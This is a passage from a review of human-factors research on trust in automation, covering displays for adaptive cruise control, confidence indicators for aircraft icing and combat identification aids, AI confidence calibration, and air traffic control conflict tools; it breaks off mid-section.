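The collision figures are weaker evidence than the published p-value of 0.025 suggests. The published test treats the five collisions as independent events, each equally likely to fall in either group. An exact two-sided version of the test gives p = 0.06, and the evidence would be even weaker if one careless driver caused several of the collisions. The reaction times and the number of brake responses support the display better because they rest on many more events.

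The display seems to have improved drivers' responses to failures without discouraging them from using the system. When cruise control was working normally, drivers had it on about two-thirds of the time, with no significant difference between the groups. The evidence that the display led drivers to switch off before trouble started is weaker. Seppelt and Lee sorted 163 driver takeovers into eight clusters, and display type made no significant difference overall or to the proportion of safe takeovers. It made a significant difference in one cluster, early takeovers in traffic, where drivers with the display made eight of the ten. With eight clusters, one such difference could easily be chance.

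In rain, the display had no significant effect on braking. Drivers mostly turned cruise control off, so they met few of the failures that the display was meant to reveal. If all 24 drivers had left it on throughout, they would have met 1,056 radar dropouts. They braked only 46 times in total, which is too little data to show whether the display was useful. Early switch-offs in rain provide a separate, small test, and the groups were almost equal: drivers without the display made 18 and drivers with it made 19.

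Perhaps the fading colour gave the drivers no new information. They could see and hear the rain, visibility fell to 10 metres at its worst, and the experimenters had advised everyone to use cruise control only where conditions allowed safe driving at a steady speed. Lee and See had recommended showing operators the context, but these drivers could already see it. Seppelt and Lee also think the fading, which signalled that the system might fail, made it harder to notice that the shape had frozen, which signalled that it had failed.

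Another result is consistent with trust lagging behind capability. For failures of the same severity, drivers used cruise control less in the second half of a spell of rain or traffic, when the system was recovering, than in the first half, when it was getting worse. Seppelt and Lee report no effect of the display on this lag. Part of the lag may be unrelated to trust, because a driver who has switched the system off must decide to press a button to turn it back on, while one who has left it on doesn't have to do anything.

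### What a comparison with no display leaves open

The drivers without the display saw nothing in its place because, according to Seppelt and Lee, production cars of the time mostly showed settings, such as the chosen speed and gap, that would not have changed during the experiment. This makes it hard to tell which feature of the display helped. The experimenters asked everyone to keep a headway of 1.5 seconds and paid a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy, but only the drivers with the display had a line on a screen marking 1.5 seconds. A plain number showing the headway might have produced some of the same benefit. The display also made headway more consistent when people drove without cruise control, which suggests the same thing, since those drives involved no automation to understand.

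The research group had compared the shape with a simpler graphic in a different task. In *Application of ecological interface design to driver support systems*, Lee, Hoffman and colleagues showed people a picture of a car's side mirror with a display drawn on it and asked whether it was safe to change lanes in front of an approaching car. One display was a horizontal bar whose length combined headway and inverse time to collision. Three were ecological designs, including the triangle. The 24 people in the first experiment watched each situation for two seconds and made 450 judgments each.

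When people had two seconds to look, they did at least as well with the bar as with the triangle, with less effort, and clearly better than with the other two ecological designs. But in situations where changing lanes was unsafe, people using the triangle tended to be more confident when they were right (a correlation of 0.44 between confidence and accuracy), while with the bar, confidence was essentially unrelated to accuracy (−0.01). In safe situations, the bar had the higher correlation, 0.66 against 0.40.

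In the second experiment, 32 people had between a quarter of a second and two seconds to read the display. Accuracy with the bar fell as the time got shorter, while accuracy with the triangle hardly changed and was the highest of the four displays at every duration. This result is more relevant to driving, because drivers rarely have two seconds to look at a display. It is some evidence that the shape of a display matters, not just whether the information is shown. But the participants sat at a monitor without steering a car or supervising automation, and nobody has shown that people would read the triangle more accurately than a bar in the cruise control task.

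### Continuous information or a warning at the limit

Many designers would leave the screen blank until something goes wrong, an approach Seppelt and Lee call display by exception, on the grounds that drivers need to watch the road and a constantly moving picture will distract them. The argument for continuous information is that a warning teaches drivers nothing until it sounds. A driver who watches the shape grow and shrink in ordinary traffic learns how the system behaves near its limits and can act before it reaches them.

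Seppelt and Lee found no sign that the display distracted drivers. Their drivers also listened to descriptions of restaurants and answered questions about them. In rain, those with the display answered in 2.9 seconds on average and those without it in 4.1, with no loss of accuracy. The difference in traffic was similar, though just short of statistical significance. Seppelt and Lee suggest that informing drivers may work better than warning them, but they did not test a warning for comparison.

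The drivers in the study stayed alert because they met 44 failures in 20 minutes. Seppelt and Lee argue that real drivers, who rarely meet failures, would neglect the system more and so gain more from the display. But real drivers could also stop looking at the display, and an alarm would then help them more because it doesn't depend on where they are looking.

He, Kanaan and Donmez tested the two kinds of information together in *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*. Their simulated car kept itself in its lane and had adaptive cruise control that could brake at up to 0.3 g. All 48 drivers had a second screen with a word-matching task they could do whenever they liked. A third of them had only icons showing which systems were on.

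Another third had a capability display, which projected up to four green bars on the road ahead. Four bars meant cruise control could cope even if the car in front stopped dead, three meant it could cope with braking of 0.8 g, and so on down to 0.4 g. The bars turned orange when the system was handling a braking car. If it couldn't handle the braking, the bars turned red, a brake symbol appeared and a beep sounded. The remaining third had all of this and a small map of the surrounding traffic that showed likely conflicts.

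Each driver faced eight situations that an attentive person could see coming, such as a line of cars catching up with a slow tractor on a bend. In four of them, the driver had to act to avoid a collision. In their study, He and colleagues looked for anticipation, which they defined as acting before the conflict became unmistakable, or at least moving a hand or foot into position.

Drivers with the capability display anticipated least. None of them acted before a conflict became obvious in any of the situations, though some moved a foot or hand into position and then waited for the alarm. The odds of any anticipation were 3.8 times higher with the plain icons and 9.8 times higher with the traffic map added. Drivers with the capability display also took longest to look at the clues on the road and spent the most time on the word task after those clues appeared. Yet they trusted the automation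 more than drivers with plain icons did, by 1.6 points on a seven-point scale. They also found it more useful and satisfying, so a designer who relied on a satisfaction survey would have chosen the display that made drivers least watchful.

Whether waiting for the alarm was misuse depends on how reliable the alarm is. In the simulator it never failed, and in situations that needed action, drivers with the capability display kept a longer minimum gap than those with plain icons, so waiting was fairly safe. In situations that the automation could handle by itself, however, the capability display led to shorter gaps than either of the other conditions. On a real road, an alarm may come late or not at all, and a driver who waited for it would then have no time to react.

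Because the bars and the alarm always came together, the experiment can't show which taught drivers to wait. The alarm seems the likelier cause, since drivers who are sure they will hear it have little reason to watch the bars. In Seppelt and Lee's study, which had no alarm, drivers braked more when a display showed the braking limit. Even with the alarm still in place, drivers who also had the traffic map anticipated more than drivers with plain icons and kept the longest gaps when they had to act. To decide whether to step in, a supervisor needs to know both what the automation can do, which the green bars showed, and what it is about to face, which the map showed. However, the map relied on perfect knowledge of other vehicles' positions and paths, which real cars could get only if the vehicles and roads around them transmitted it.

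### A null result with cruise control always on

Drivers can also be confused about whether the radar has detected the car ahead. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Acceptance of Connected, Automation-Assisted Cruise Control* (2018) reports a simulator experiment with 96 drivers. One display showed only that cruise control was on. Another added the word "TRACKING" in green or "NO TRACK" in red. The most detailed display added a video of the road with a green box around the car the radar was following. Half the drivers had ordinary adaptive cruise control. The other half had a version that also received radio messages from the car ahead, so it accelerated less abruptly when the radar lost contact.

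The display made no significant difference to how much people used cruise control, how often they braked to override it, how much they trusted it or how hard they found the task. The car's behavior did matter, as drivers of the gentler version overrode it 0.7 times on average, compared with 2.0 for the ordinary version, and trusted it more. Both versions lost track of the car ahead about 40 times on the bends, so people were responding to what the car did after a loss, not to the number of losses.

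This is weak evidence against displays, because the experiment left drivers little to decide. The experimenters had told them to keep cruise control on whenever possible, and they did so 97% to 98% of the time. All the drivers had learned beforehand that the system could lose track of the car ahead on hills and bends and would then speed up. The car ahead kept a steady 50 mph, two seconds in front, with no other traffic. A display can hardly improve reliance when instructions already keep it near 100% and the correct response is nearly always to do nothing. With only one other vehicle on the road, the video also couldn't show drivers when the radar had picked out a car in the wrong lane, which is its main purpose.

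The eye-tracking results are more informative. Drivers with the two richer displays looked at them about 2% of the time, and no glance lasted longer than 0.73 seconds. They looked more on bends and when the gap was closing, when the display had something to show but the road also most needed watching. The Federal Highway Administration judged the glances too short and infrequent to be a concern, but recommended further tests in heavier traffic.

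### Teaching drivers the limits instead

A cheaper alternative to a display is to explain the limits beforehand, as carmakers already do in owner's manuals. *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023) compared two kinds of training video for adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. One described a range of situations the systems handle badly. The other focused on the driver's responsibility to keep watching, and used a couple of situations to show what happens when a driver keeps watching and when a driver doesn't.

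DeGuzman first surveyed drivers who had used such systems and found that their trust and intended reliance did not differ significantly with how much they knew about the limitations. An online study of the two videos then found few differences in how well people judged when to take over. But straight after watching, those who had seen the limitations video tended towards taking manual control and expecting the systems to fail. Two people who had never used the systems said they now wouldn't, because there were so many limitations and so little obvious benefit. This tendency had faded several weeks later. By then only three participants had encountered a limitation they had learned about, so most had had no chance to practise recognising one.

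In the behavioural test, 40 drivers in a simulator faced the same kinds of traffic situation that He and colleagues had used. Thirteen drivers saw the limitations video, 13 saw the responsibility video and 14 saw neither. Every car had an attention monitor, which showed a red eye symbol after the driver had looked away from the road for three seconds and beeped after four.

Before any sign of trouble appeared, drivers who had seen the responsibility video made 65% fewer long glances (three seconds or more) at a distracting task than those who had seen the limitations video, and 75% fewer than those with no training. When they took over, they did so earlier than both other groups. They were also more likely than untrained drivers to anticipate a car cutting in, which both videos had covered, but not braking ahead, which neither video had covered. The limitations video did not produce these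 gains.

Even so, the results don't show that responsibility training made driving safer. It had no significant effect on whether drivers took over or on the minimum gap they kept. The groups were small, and the simulator session came right after the video, so the study doesn't show whether the training's effects would last. DeGuzman suggests combining responsibility training with some information on limitations.

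A list of limitations achieved so little because a driver who knows that cruise control brakes at no more than 0.28 g still has to work out, in traffic, how hard the car would need to brake. Seppelt and Lee had told all their drivers about this limit, and the group with only that fact reacted more slowly and had the five collisions. The display showed the same limit as a line that drivers could compare with the current situation. Training may be better suited to giving people a reason to look at the display.

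### What production cars show

Cars on sale today mostly have simpler displays than the triangle or the green bars. They typically show a small car ahead, with blocks or a coloured strip for the gap, and coloured lane lines when steering assistance is active. These graphics indicate which functions are on and what they have detected.

Even an automated system's current status is hard to convey. Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation*, showed 80 people videos filmed from the driver's seat of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class, with the instrument panel in view. (Level 2 automation controls both speed and steering while the driver supervises.) Half the participants saw a simple layout and half a complex one, and half received an introduction to the display. The introduction helped them notice when lane centring had temporarily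 stopped working and understand why. But neither the introduction nor the layout helped them recognise when cruise control had detected a car ahead, had adjusted the speed or had at first missed a car. Mueller and colleagues conclude that basic training helps people notice messages that may call for action, but not indicators that are always on the screen.

That finding is evidence against always preferring continuous information. A small car icon that appears or disappears is continuous, but people overlook it. Seppelt and Lee's triangle moves and grows as the danger increases, so changes are easier to see. The participants in Mueller and colleagues' study were also watching videos, so they couldn't feel the car slow down and had nothing at stake if they missed a symbol.

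Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) examined a wider range of designs in *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers' understanding*. They identified the common elements of 23 displays from 20 car brands, then built 45 versions by combining three cruise control graphics, five steering graphics and three ways of handling the hands-on-wheel reminder. They showed one version to each of 1,080 people who had used Level 2 automation, and asked who was controlling the speed and steering and whether the driver's hands had to be on the wheel.

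The cruise control and steering graphics had no significant effect on the answers. People disagreed widely about how the driver and the car shared the work, whichever version they saw. Trust did not change either. But the reminder raised the share who correctly said that drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel, from 82.5% with no reminder to 87.8% with a picture of hands on a wheel and 94.4% with the picture and the words "Keep hands on steering wheel".

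Those percentages probably overstate how well the displays work. The introduction to the questionnaire had just told everyone that drivers of such cars must keep their hands on the wheel, and more than one in six of those who saw no reminder still failed to say so. Kim and colleagues also used still images, which cannot show a gap closing or a lane marking disappearing. Their results are evidence about whether drivers know their role, but not about whether drivers would notice the car reaching a limit or what they would do about it.

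International rules also focus on the driver's role. UN Regulation No. 171, which came into force in 2024, covers systems that assist with both speed and steering while the driver remains responsible. It requires the car to show whether the system is active or on standby, to monitor whether the driver is engaged, and to alert a driver who is not. These indications are more like the icons and reminders that Kim and colleagues tested than like a triangle that grows as the car nears its braking limit.

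## Aircraft icing and soldier identification: aids that display their own reliability

The fading triangle warned drivers that rain might blind the radar but did not show how likely that was. Researchers working with pilots and with soldiers have tested aids that display their reliability as a number or a graphic. Both groups have only seconds to act on advice that is sometimes wrong.

### Ice on the wing and ice on the tail

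Ice disturbs the flow of air over a wing, so an aircraft carrying ice can stall (suddenly lose lift) at a speed that would normally be safe. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who describe a research programme called the Smart Icing System, note that changes in an aircraft's performance and control are difficult to sense. Icing sensors at the time mainly detected the ice itself, and no instrument showed pilots how badly it was affecting the aircraft.

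A pilot also needs to know where the ice is, because the response to a wing stall makes a tailplane stall worse, and vice versa. If the wing is about to stall, she should lower the nose and add power. The tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, normally holds the nose up by pushing down. If ice makes it stall, the nose drops, and she has to pull back on the controls and usually retract the flaps. Deters, Dimock and Selig simulated both dangers for the Smart Icing System project, using a Twin Otter, a small propeller aircraft. In one scenario the tail stalled during a steep descent, and in the other the aircraft rolled unexpectedly during an emergency approach.

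In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Nadine Sarter, who worked on the same programme, and a colleague compared two kinds of icing aid: status displays, which describe the problem, and command displays, which tell the pilot what to do. Both helped when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the harm was greatest with command displays and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. Sarter and her colleague concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

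Pilots must still decide whether to believe a status display. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether they decide better when the aid also displays its confidence. The aid helped pilots detect and handle icing, using a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half of them knew only the aid's overall reliability, which was 70%. The other half saw a graph of its confidence in the current case and the previous four. According to *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality* (Spain, 2009), that confidence varied among 89%, 50% and 25%.

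Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls and estimated its accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, as a pilot must after mistaking tail ice for wing ice. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, adds that pilots who knew only the overall figure made twice as many errors on the main task. These pilots were also more likely to follow the aid when they shouldn't have, especially when workload was high.

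An invented example shows how such a gain could arise. Suppose the aid diagnoses 100 cases of icing, with a confidence of 89% in 64 of them, 50% in 16 and 25% in 20. If those figures are accurate, it is right in about 57 + 8 + 5 = 70 cases. A pilot who knows only the 70% figure, and cannot do better by herself, does best to follow the aid every time, and she will be wrong in 30 cases. If she also sees the confidence for each case, she can reject the aid's diagnosis whenever it shows 25%. If wing ice and tail ice are the only possibilities, she will then be right in 15 of those 20 cases instead of 5, and her errors will fall from 30 to 20. She can also look for other evidence in the 16 cases at 50%, where the aid is no better than chance.

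The experiment is good evidence that updating helped more than a general warning about imperfect automation, because the comparison group also knew that the aid was often wrong. But the graph showed both the aid's current confidence and a short history, so it is unclear from this result whether pilots needed both. Spain also objects that McGuirl and Sarter inferred trust from how often pilots complied with the aid instead of measuring it directly, though this matters less to a designer than the fall in stalls.

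It is harder to tell whether the graph distracted pilots. They also had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which happened once per session, and every pilot in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the confidence display added no burden. Price points out that a test that everyone fails cannot show whether one display demands more attention than another.

### What "unknown" tells a soldier

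Soldiers sometimes shoot at their own side because they cannot tell who is in front of them. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001) describes two combat identification aids that let a soldier send a microwave or laser signal at a possible target. If the target returns the signal, it is a friend. In one arrangement, the sender is on the soldier's rifle, and the transponders that reply are on friendly soldiers' helmets.

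If no reply comes back, the aid displays "unknown". The target may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is broken or blocked. A reply is strong evidence that the target is a friend, but "unknown" is a less reliable sign of an enemy where friends are common, as with Patriot's missile symbol.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the exact relation. Let h be the share of targets that are hostile and m the share of friends who fail to reply. Suppose there are no civilians and no enemy ever sends a friendly reply. Then the probability that an "unknown" target is hostile is

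P(hostile | unknown) = h / (h + m × (1 − h)).

The table applies this to two places where one friend in ten fails to reply. In the first, 90% of the people a soldier meets are friendly, and in the second only 10% are.

| Out of 100 targets | Friends common | Friends rare |
|---|---|---|
| Friends who reply ("friend") | 81 | 9 |
| Friends who do not reply ("unknown") | 9 | 1 |
| Enemies ("unknown") | 10 | 90 |
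| Chance that an "unknown" target is hostile | 10 ÷ 19 = 53% | 90 ÷ 91 = 99% |
| Aid correct overall, counting "unknown" as hostile | 91% | 99% |

In both places, a missing reply multiplies the odds that the target is hostile by ten, because enemies never reply and friends fail to reply one time in ten. The odds rise from 1:9 to 10:9, just above even, where friends are common, and from 9:1 to 90:1 where friends are rare.

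For a soldier who spends equal time in the two places, the aid is correct 95% of the time. This *average reliability* is a poor guide to either place. The aid's *context reliability* is 91% where friends are common and 99% where they are rare. But even the 91% is misleading for a soldier looking at the word "unknown", because it includes all 81 correct "friend" responses. To make her decision, she needs to know how often "unknown" is correct in that place, which is 53% of the time.

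The aid's confidence in a single output, or *case confidence*, can also differ. Suppose the aid can detect that a wall is partly blocking its signal, and that half of all friends fail to reply when this happens. Where friends are common, with 90 friends and 10 enemies behind such walls, 45 of the friends would come up as "unknown", along with the 10 enemies. The chance that one of these "unknown" targets is hostile is therefore 10 ÷ 55, or 18%. Some pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's experiment saw a figure of this kind, which changed from one diagnosis to the next, while the others knew only the aid's average reliability.

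### Telling people how far to rely on "unknown"

Knowing the probability is useful only if it changes how readily the soldier fires. If shooting a friend is nine times as bad as failing to shoot an enemy, she should fire only when the target is more than 90% likely to be hostile. Where friends are common, a target that gets an "unknown" response is much less likely than that to be hostile. She should hold fire unless what she sees for herself, such as a uniform or a weapon, is at least eight times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend. Where friends are rare, an "unknown" target is already more than 90% likely to be hostile, and she should fire unless what she sees is at least ten times as likely to come from a friend as from an enemy.

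Psychologists call this readiness to give one answer rather than the other *response bias*, and distinguish it from *sensitivity*, which is how well a person can tell the two kinds of target apart. A person is relying on the aid appropriately if their response bias changes by the right amount when the aid's reliability changes. Experimenters can use response bias to help measure reliance without asking people how much they trust the aid.

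In 2009, Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands used this measure in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*. Twenty-four people did a simulated identification task with and without an aid whose reliability varied. The experimenters told half of them how reliable the aid was, and the rest had to work it out by using the aid. Response bias followed the aid's reliability more appropriately among those who had been told.

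People's trust in the aid's responses was correlated with how reliable they believed the aid was and with how much they relied on it. Their belief about its reliability was not correlated with their reliance, but with so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest correlation. The results are consistent with Lee and See's model, in which beliefs influence attitudes such as trust, which in turn influence behaviour.

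A reliability figure that soldiers hear before a mission will go out of date if they move to a place with more friendly troops. In *Beyond Identity* (2011), Heather Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson therefore put the reliability on the display. They tested four formats. Each showed reliability as either a pie chart or a random mesh, a patch of scattered coloured cells in which the mixture of colours represents the proportion. Each also either combined reliability with the target's identity in one graphic or showed the two separately.

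In the first experiment, people used the displays while engaging targets in a simulated battle. They relied on the aid more appropriately when a single graphic showed both identity and reliability, probably because they couldn't read the identification without also seeing how reliable it was. People with the random mesh were better at telling friends from enemies than people with the pie chart. In the second experiment, people briefly saw still scenes from the simulation, and the mesh had this advantage only when reliability was low. This limitation makes the mesh only slightly less useful, because keeping people from firing on "unknown" alone matters most when reliability is low.

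*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* tested a similar aid on a firing range. Twelve military police soldiers fired real rifles while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light, with an aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability had significant effects. This confirms that an aid's reliability matters in more realistic conditions than a simulation on a screen, but the experiment did not compare different ways of displaying that reliability.

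A real aid would also need data to calculate the reliability figure. Engineers can measure how often transponders fail, but a rifle-mounted sender cannot count the friendly troops in a valley. That number has to come from a commander or a shared map, and the Patriot battery in the Tornado accident was cut off from nearly everyone who could have supplied it. If the number was out of date, the aid would display a precise but incorrect figure. A soldier who moved from the place where friends are rare to the place where they are common might still see 99% beside "unknown" when the true figure was 53%.

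### Confidence in the target or confidence in the aid

A percentage can also mislead people who misunderstand what it measures. Spain asked 115 people to search simulated radar images for hidden military targets. They sometimes had advice from an aid with a confidence of 75%, 50% or 25%, and sometimes had none. He described the aid to some participants as an expert system and to others as a novice.

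Price explains that in a closely related experiment, which Spain published with James Bliss, the confidence percentage shown with each image was the chance that it contained a target. A target was present in 75% of the images marked 75%, half of those marked 50%, and a quarter of those marked 25%. A reading of 25% was as informative as one of 75%, because it meant that the image probably had no target.

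Spain's participants did not seem to read it that way. Their trust suggested that they treated the aid like a human adviser, whose hesitation suggests that he does not know. As a result, they trusted it inappropriately when its confidence was low. Displayed confidence affected how well people detected targets, particularly when the images were poor and they had little other information. But they also raised more false alarms as the aid's confidence increased and when it was labeled "expert".

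Designers could reduce this confusion by always stating the more likely answer, so that "25% target" becomes "75% no target". Similarly, in the icing example, a pilot might take 25% confidence in tail ice to mean that the aid was useless, when it was good evidence of wing ice.

### When the displayed confidence is wrong

All these calculations assume that the displayed figure is accurate. An aid's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the aid is correct. For example, about 80% of the outputs it displays at 80% should be correct. (This is separate from the calibration of a person's trust.) Price notes that McGuirl and Sarter defined system confidence as an accurate prediction of the aid's own accuracy. Their pilots therefore had better information than a real aid may provide.

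Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when an AI's displayed confidence is wrong. In their first experiment, 126 people guessed which of three cities a photograph showed. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence in that answer, shown as a percentage, and could change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its displayed confidence averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

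| First experiment | Shown as 60% (underconfident) | Shown as 70% (calibrated) | Shown as 80% (overconfident) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of the AI's advice | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Gain in accuracy from using the AI, in percentage points | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| People who judged the AI's calibration wrongly | 30 of 42 | not compared here | 31 of 42 |

An error of only ten points in either direction reduced the benefit of the advice by about 40% to 45%. Li and colleagues' measure of misuse rose from 28% with the calibrated AI to 41% with the overconfident one, and their measure of disuse rose from 73% to 83% with the underconfident one. Both rates evidently have different denominators from the adoption rate, since people could not reject 73% of all correct advice, accept 28% of all wrong advice and still adopt 57% overall. The rates are useful for comparing the groups, but they don't measure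 how often people went wrong.

Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, so they would not have revealed the problem. Most people with a miscalibrated AI thought its confidence was about right. This is hard to judge from a few dozen answers, because an aid that is right 70% of the time will often score anywhere between 60% and 80% over 30 answers by chance.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues helped participants judge the AI before the main task. They told people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, marked each answer as right or wrong, and showed the AI's overall performance at the end. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. People misused the overconfident AI less but rejected more of its good advice, and overall results did not significantly improve.

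The participants correctly learned that the AI was overconfident, but they then trusted its answers less as well as its percentages. When an AI displays 80% and is correct 70% of the time, the right response is to subtract ten points from the displayed figure. Ratings of trust in the overconfident AI's predictions were 5.2 without the help and 4.4 with it, although its accuracy was the same in both experiments. The same help did not significantly change trust in the calibrated AI. A designer who finds that an aid is overconfident should therefore correct the figure before displaying it, because a warning beside a wrong figure leaves people to make the correction themselves.

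Li and colleagues compared only averages, and an aid can have the right average but still be useless for judging individual cases. An aid that displayed 70% beside every answer and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, yet its users would have no more help in choosing between answers than McGuirl and Sarter's first group had. The percentage must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Lee and See call this requirement resolution when they apply it to trust.

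The photo task also kept the AI's accuracy constant, while an icing aid or a combat aid may become less reliable within minutes. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, treat this as a separate problem from forming initial trust and argue that people need to recalibrate when a system's performance fluctuates or its advice conflicts with other sources. A confidence figure that was accurate last month can make recalibration harder if nobody has checked it under the new conditions.

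### When people gain nothing from the figure

Price compared many ways of displaying confidence, including numbers, bars, pie charts, colours, verbal categories and faces with different expressions. Her participants chose a prescription drug plan with the help of an aid. They could accept its suggestion, reject it, or look more closely before deciding. The type of display had no effect on trust, and people with a confidence display did no better than people without one. Price suspected that participants may have judged the aid by its reliability instead, which they could have learned from the feedback they got after every choice.

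She offers another reason why confidence might help in some tasks and not in others. An extra clue can improve people's answers when they lack information, as they do when searching a blurred radar image. But when they have plenty of information and too little time or attention to compare it all, as with fifteen drug plans, a confidence figure is one more thing to process. Pilots in icing conditions may have both problems, since they cannot easily see or feel what the ice is doing to the tail and they are busy flying an approach. The drug-plan result therefore does not contradict the simulator result. It does support Price's advice to test a confidence display against having none before paying for it, since accurate confidence is difficult to compute.

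A display that changes behaviour may reduce one kind of error while increasing another. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people who saw an AI's confidence over-relied on the AI less but under-relied on it more than people who did not, and the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. A 2024 experiment on uncrewed vehicles likewise found that confidence information did not improve people's use of advice.

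*Are You Really Sure?* also examined how well people judged their own answers. People whose self-confidence did not match their correctness more often relied on the AI inappropriately, whether or not the AI's confidence matched its correctness. When neither the person's confidence nor the AI's was accurate, a correct final decision was extremely hard to reach. A supervisor who can see the aid's confidence still has to judge how likely she is to be right herself.

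## Air traffic control: showing the reasons for advice and where it is less reliable

An air traffic controller usually has more time to act than a pilot with ice on the tail or a soldier facing a stranger. In the upper airspace, she must keep aircraft at similar heights at least 5 nautical miles apart. If two aircraft are due to pass closer than that, which controllers call a conflict, she may have several minutes to change the course, speed or height of one of them. Automation can help by predicting conflicts or advising how to resolve them. In those minutes she can check the advice herself as well as read a confidence figure, if the display gives her the means.

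### A prediction tool that depends on flight plans

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes two tools that US controllers had for predicting conflicts. Conflict Alert projects each aircraft's current speed and heading two or three minutes ahead. Conflict Probe also uses flight plans and the route changes that controllers have approved, so it can predict likely conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. This longer forecast is less reliable when aircraft depart from those plans, which would happen more often under "free flight", a proposal to let pilots choose and change their own routes.

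Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues studied this problem from the late 1990s. In an experiment with Ulla Metzger, Parasuraman found that when a conflict aid worked reliably in simulated free flight, it improved experienced controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. Controllers would lose these benefits if they rejected such an aid altogether, so they need to doubt it selectively.

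Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, tested whether warning air traffic controllers beforehand would lead them to doubt an automated tool specifically in situations where it was less reliable. The controllers used the tool to look for conflicts in a real-time simulation. It was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in free flight, where some aircraft left their flight plans. One group received a small amount of training about this difference, and the other did not.

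The trained controllers trusted the tool less in free flight, as Masalonis had predicted, so their trust had more of the temporal specificity that Lee and See recommend. Overall performance did not differ between the groups. Trained controllers reported more real conflicts but also more false ones, so training shifted their response bias. This shift may still be worthwhile because a missed conflict is far worse than a needless check, but not if the extra checks keep a controller from noticing something else.

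Training also made controllers more likely to report, on a new questionnaire, that they accepted the tool's judgments without question. Masalonis considers this generally appropriate. Perhaps people who know where a tool fails feel safer relying on it elsewhere. But the questionnaire covered use in general, so it doesn't show whether trained controllers questioned the tool in free flight, where they most needed to. Trust ratings were related to unquestioning acceptance only in the untrained group. Untrained controllers, who lacked the trained group's rule about the traffic, may have gone by a general feeling about the tool.

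After this kind of training, controllers still have to remember the rule and recognise when it applies. A display could do this for them by marking any aircraft that has left its flight plan and every prediction that involves such an aircraft.

### Knowing the limits when there is no time to check

Masalonis later studied the question again with colleagues working for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, asked 16 volunteers with no experience of managing traffic flow to reroute aircraft around severe weather. Each route had a score that combined weather, delay and congestion in two areas of airspace, and the volunteers had to pick the route with the highest score. An aid, whose reliability was either high or low, recommended one or more routes. Half the volunteers had extra training in how the aid arrived at its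 recommendations and when to trust them.

When workload was low, the trained and untrained groups did about equally well, and an unreliable aid did little harm because people had time to compare the routes themselves. People relied on the aid more when workload was high. An unreliable aid then hurt their performance, and the trained group did better than the untrained group. The training made no difference in scenarios without an aid, so it evidently helped people use the aid rather than making them better at choosing routes.

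Price's drug-plan study suggested that a confidence figure is one more thing to process when people are short of time. The rerouting result doesn't contradict this, because the volunteers had learned the aid's limits beforehand and did not have to read anything new. The rerouting result may not apply to professionals, since the volunteers were novices and the two groups were small.

### What a reliability figure should count

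A display that marked the less reliable situations might also give a reliability figure for each. For Conflict Probe, even an overall figure is hard to define. The tool's warnings appeared only on a second screen beside the main radar display, and a controller working alone in heavy traffic might hardly look at that screen. Rein and colleagues wanted to know whether the tool was accurate enough to move its warnings to the radar display. Controllers generally believed it gave too many false alerts.

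Rein and colleagues pooled 12 studies of imperfect aids and estimated that an aid improves performance once it is right more than about 65% of the time. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. Whether Conflict Probe met this threshold depended on whether they counted the harmless pairs of aircraft it had correctly ignored as correct answers. It scored above 72% with all of them counted and below 39% with none.

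An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pairs of aircraft are in conflict, and the tool flags 9 of these and 21 harmless pairs. It is right about 978 of the 1,000 pairs, or 98%. Without the 969 pairs it correctly ignored, that falls to 9 of 31, or 29%. A controller looking at an alert needs a third figure, the share of alerts that are correct, which is 9 of 30, or 30%. Showing "98% reliable" beside each alert would badly mislead her, as a combat aid's overall reliability would mislead a soldier.

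Rein and colleagues argue that an aid's responses should raise its accuracy score only to the extent that they give the controller useful information. For example, two aircraft at opposite ends of the sector flying away from each other are an easy case, and the controller learns nothing from the aid's silence about them. They recommend asking working controllers which pairs of aircraft should count toward the score.

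### How the solution space diagram works

Some automation recommends an instruction, such as "turn right 15 degrees", as well as making predictions. Researchers at Delft University of Technology developed the solution space diagram. Kim's *Enhancement of Air Traffic Controller's Task Engagement for Smooth Transition* describes it as a tool that helps controllers diagnose faults in automated conflict detection and resolution. The diagram applies ecological interface design to air traffic, so it shows which instructions would cause a conflict with other aircraft rather than the automation's calculations.

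The basic version, for aircraft at the same height, takes four steps to draw:

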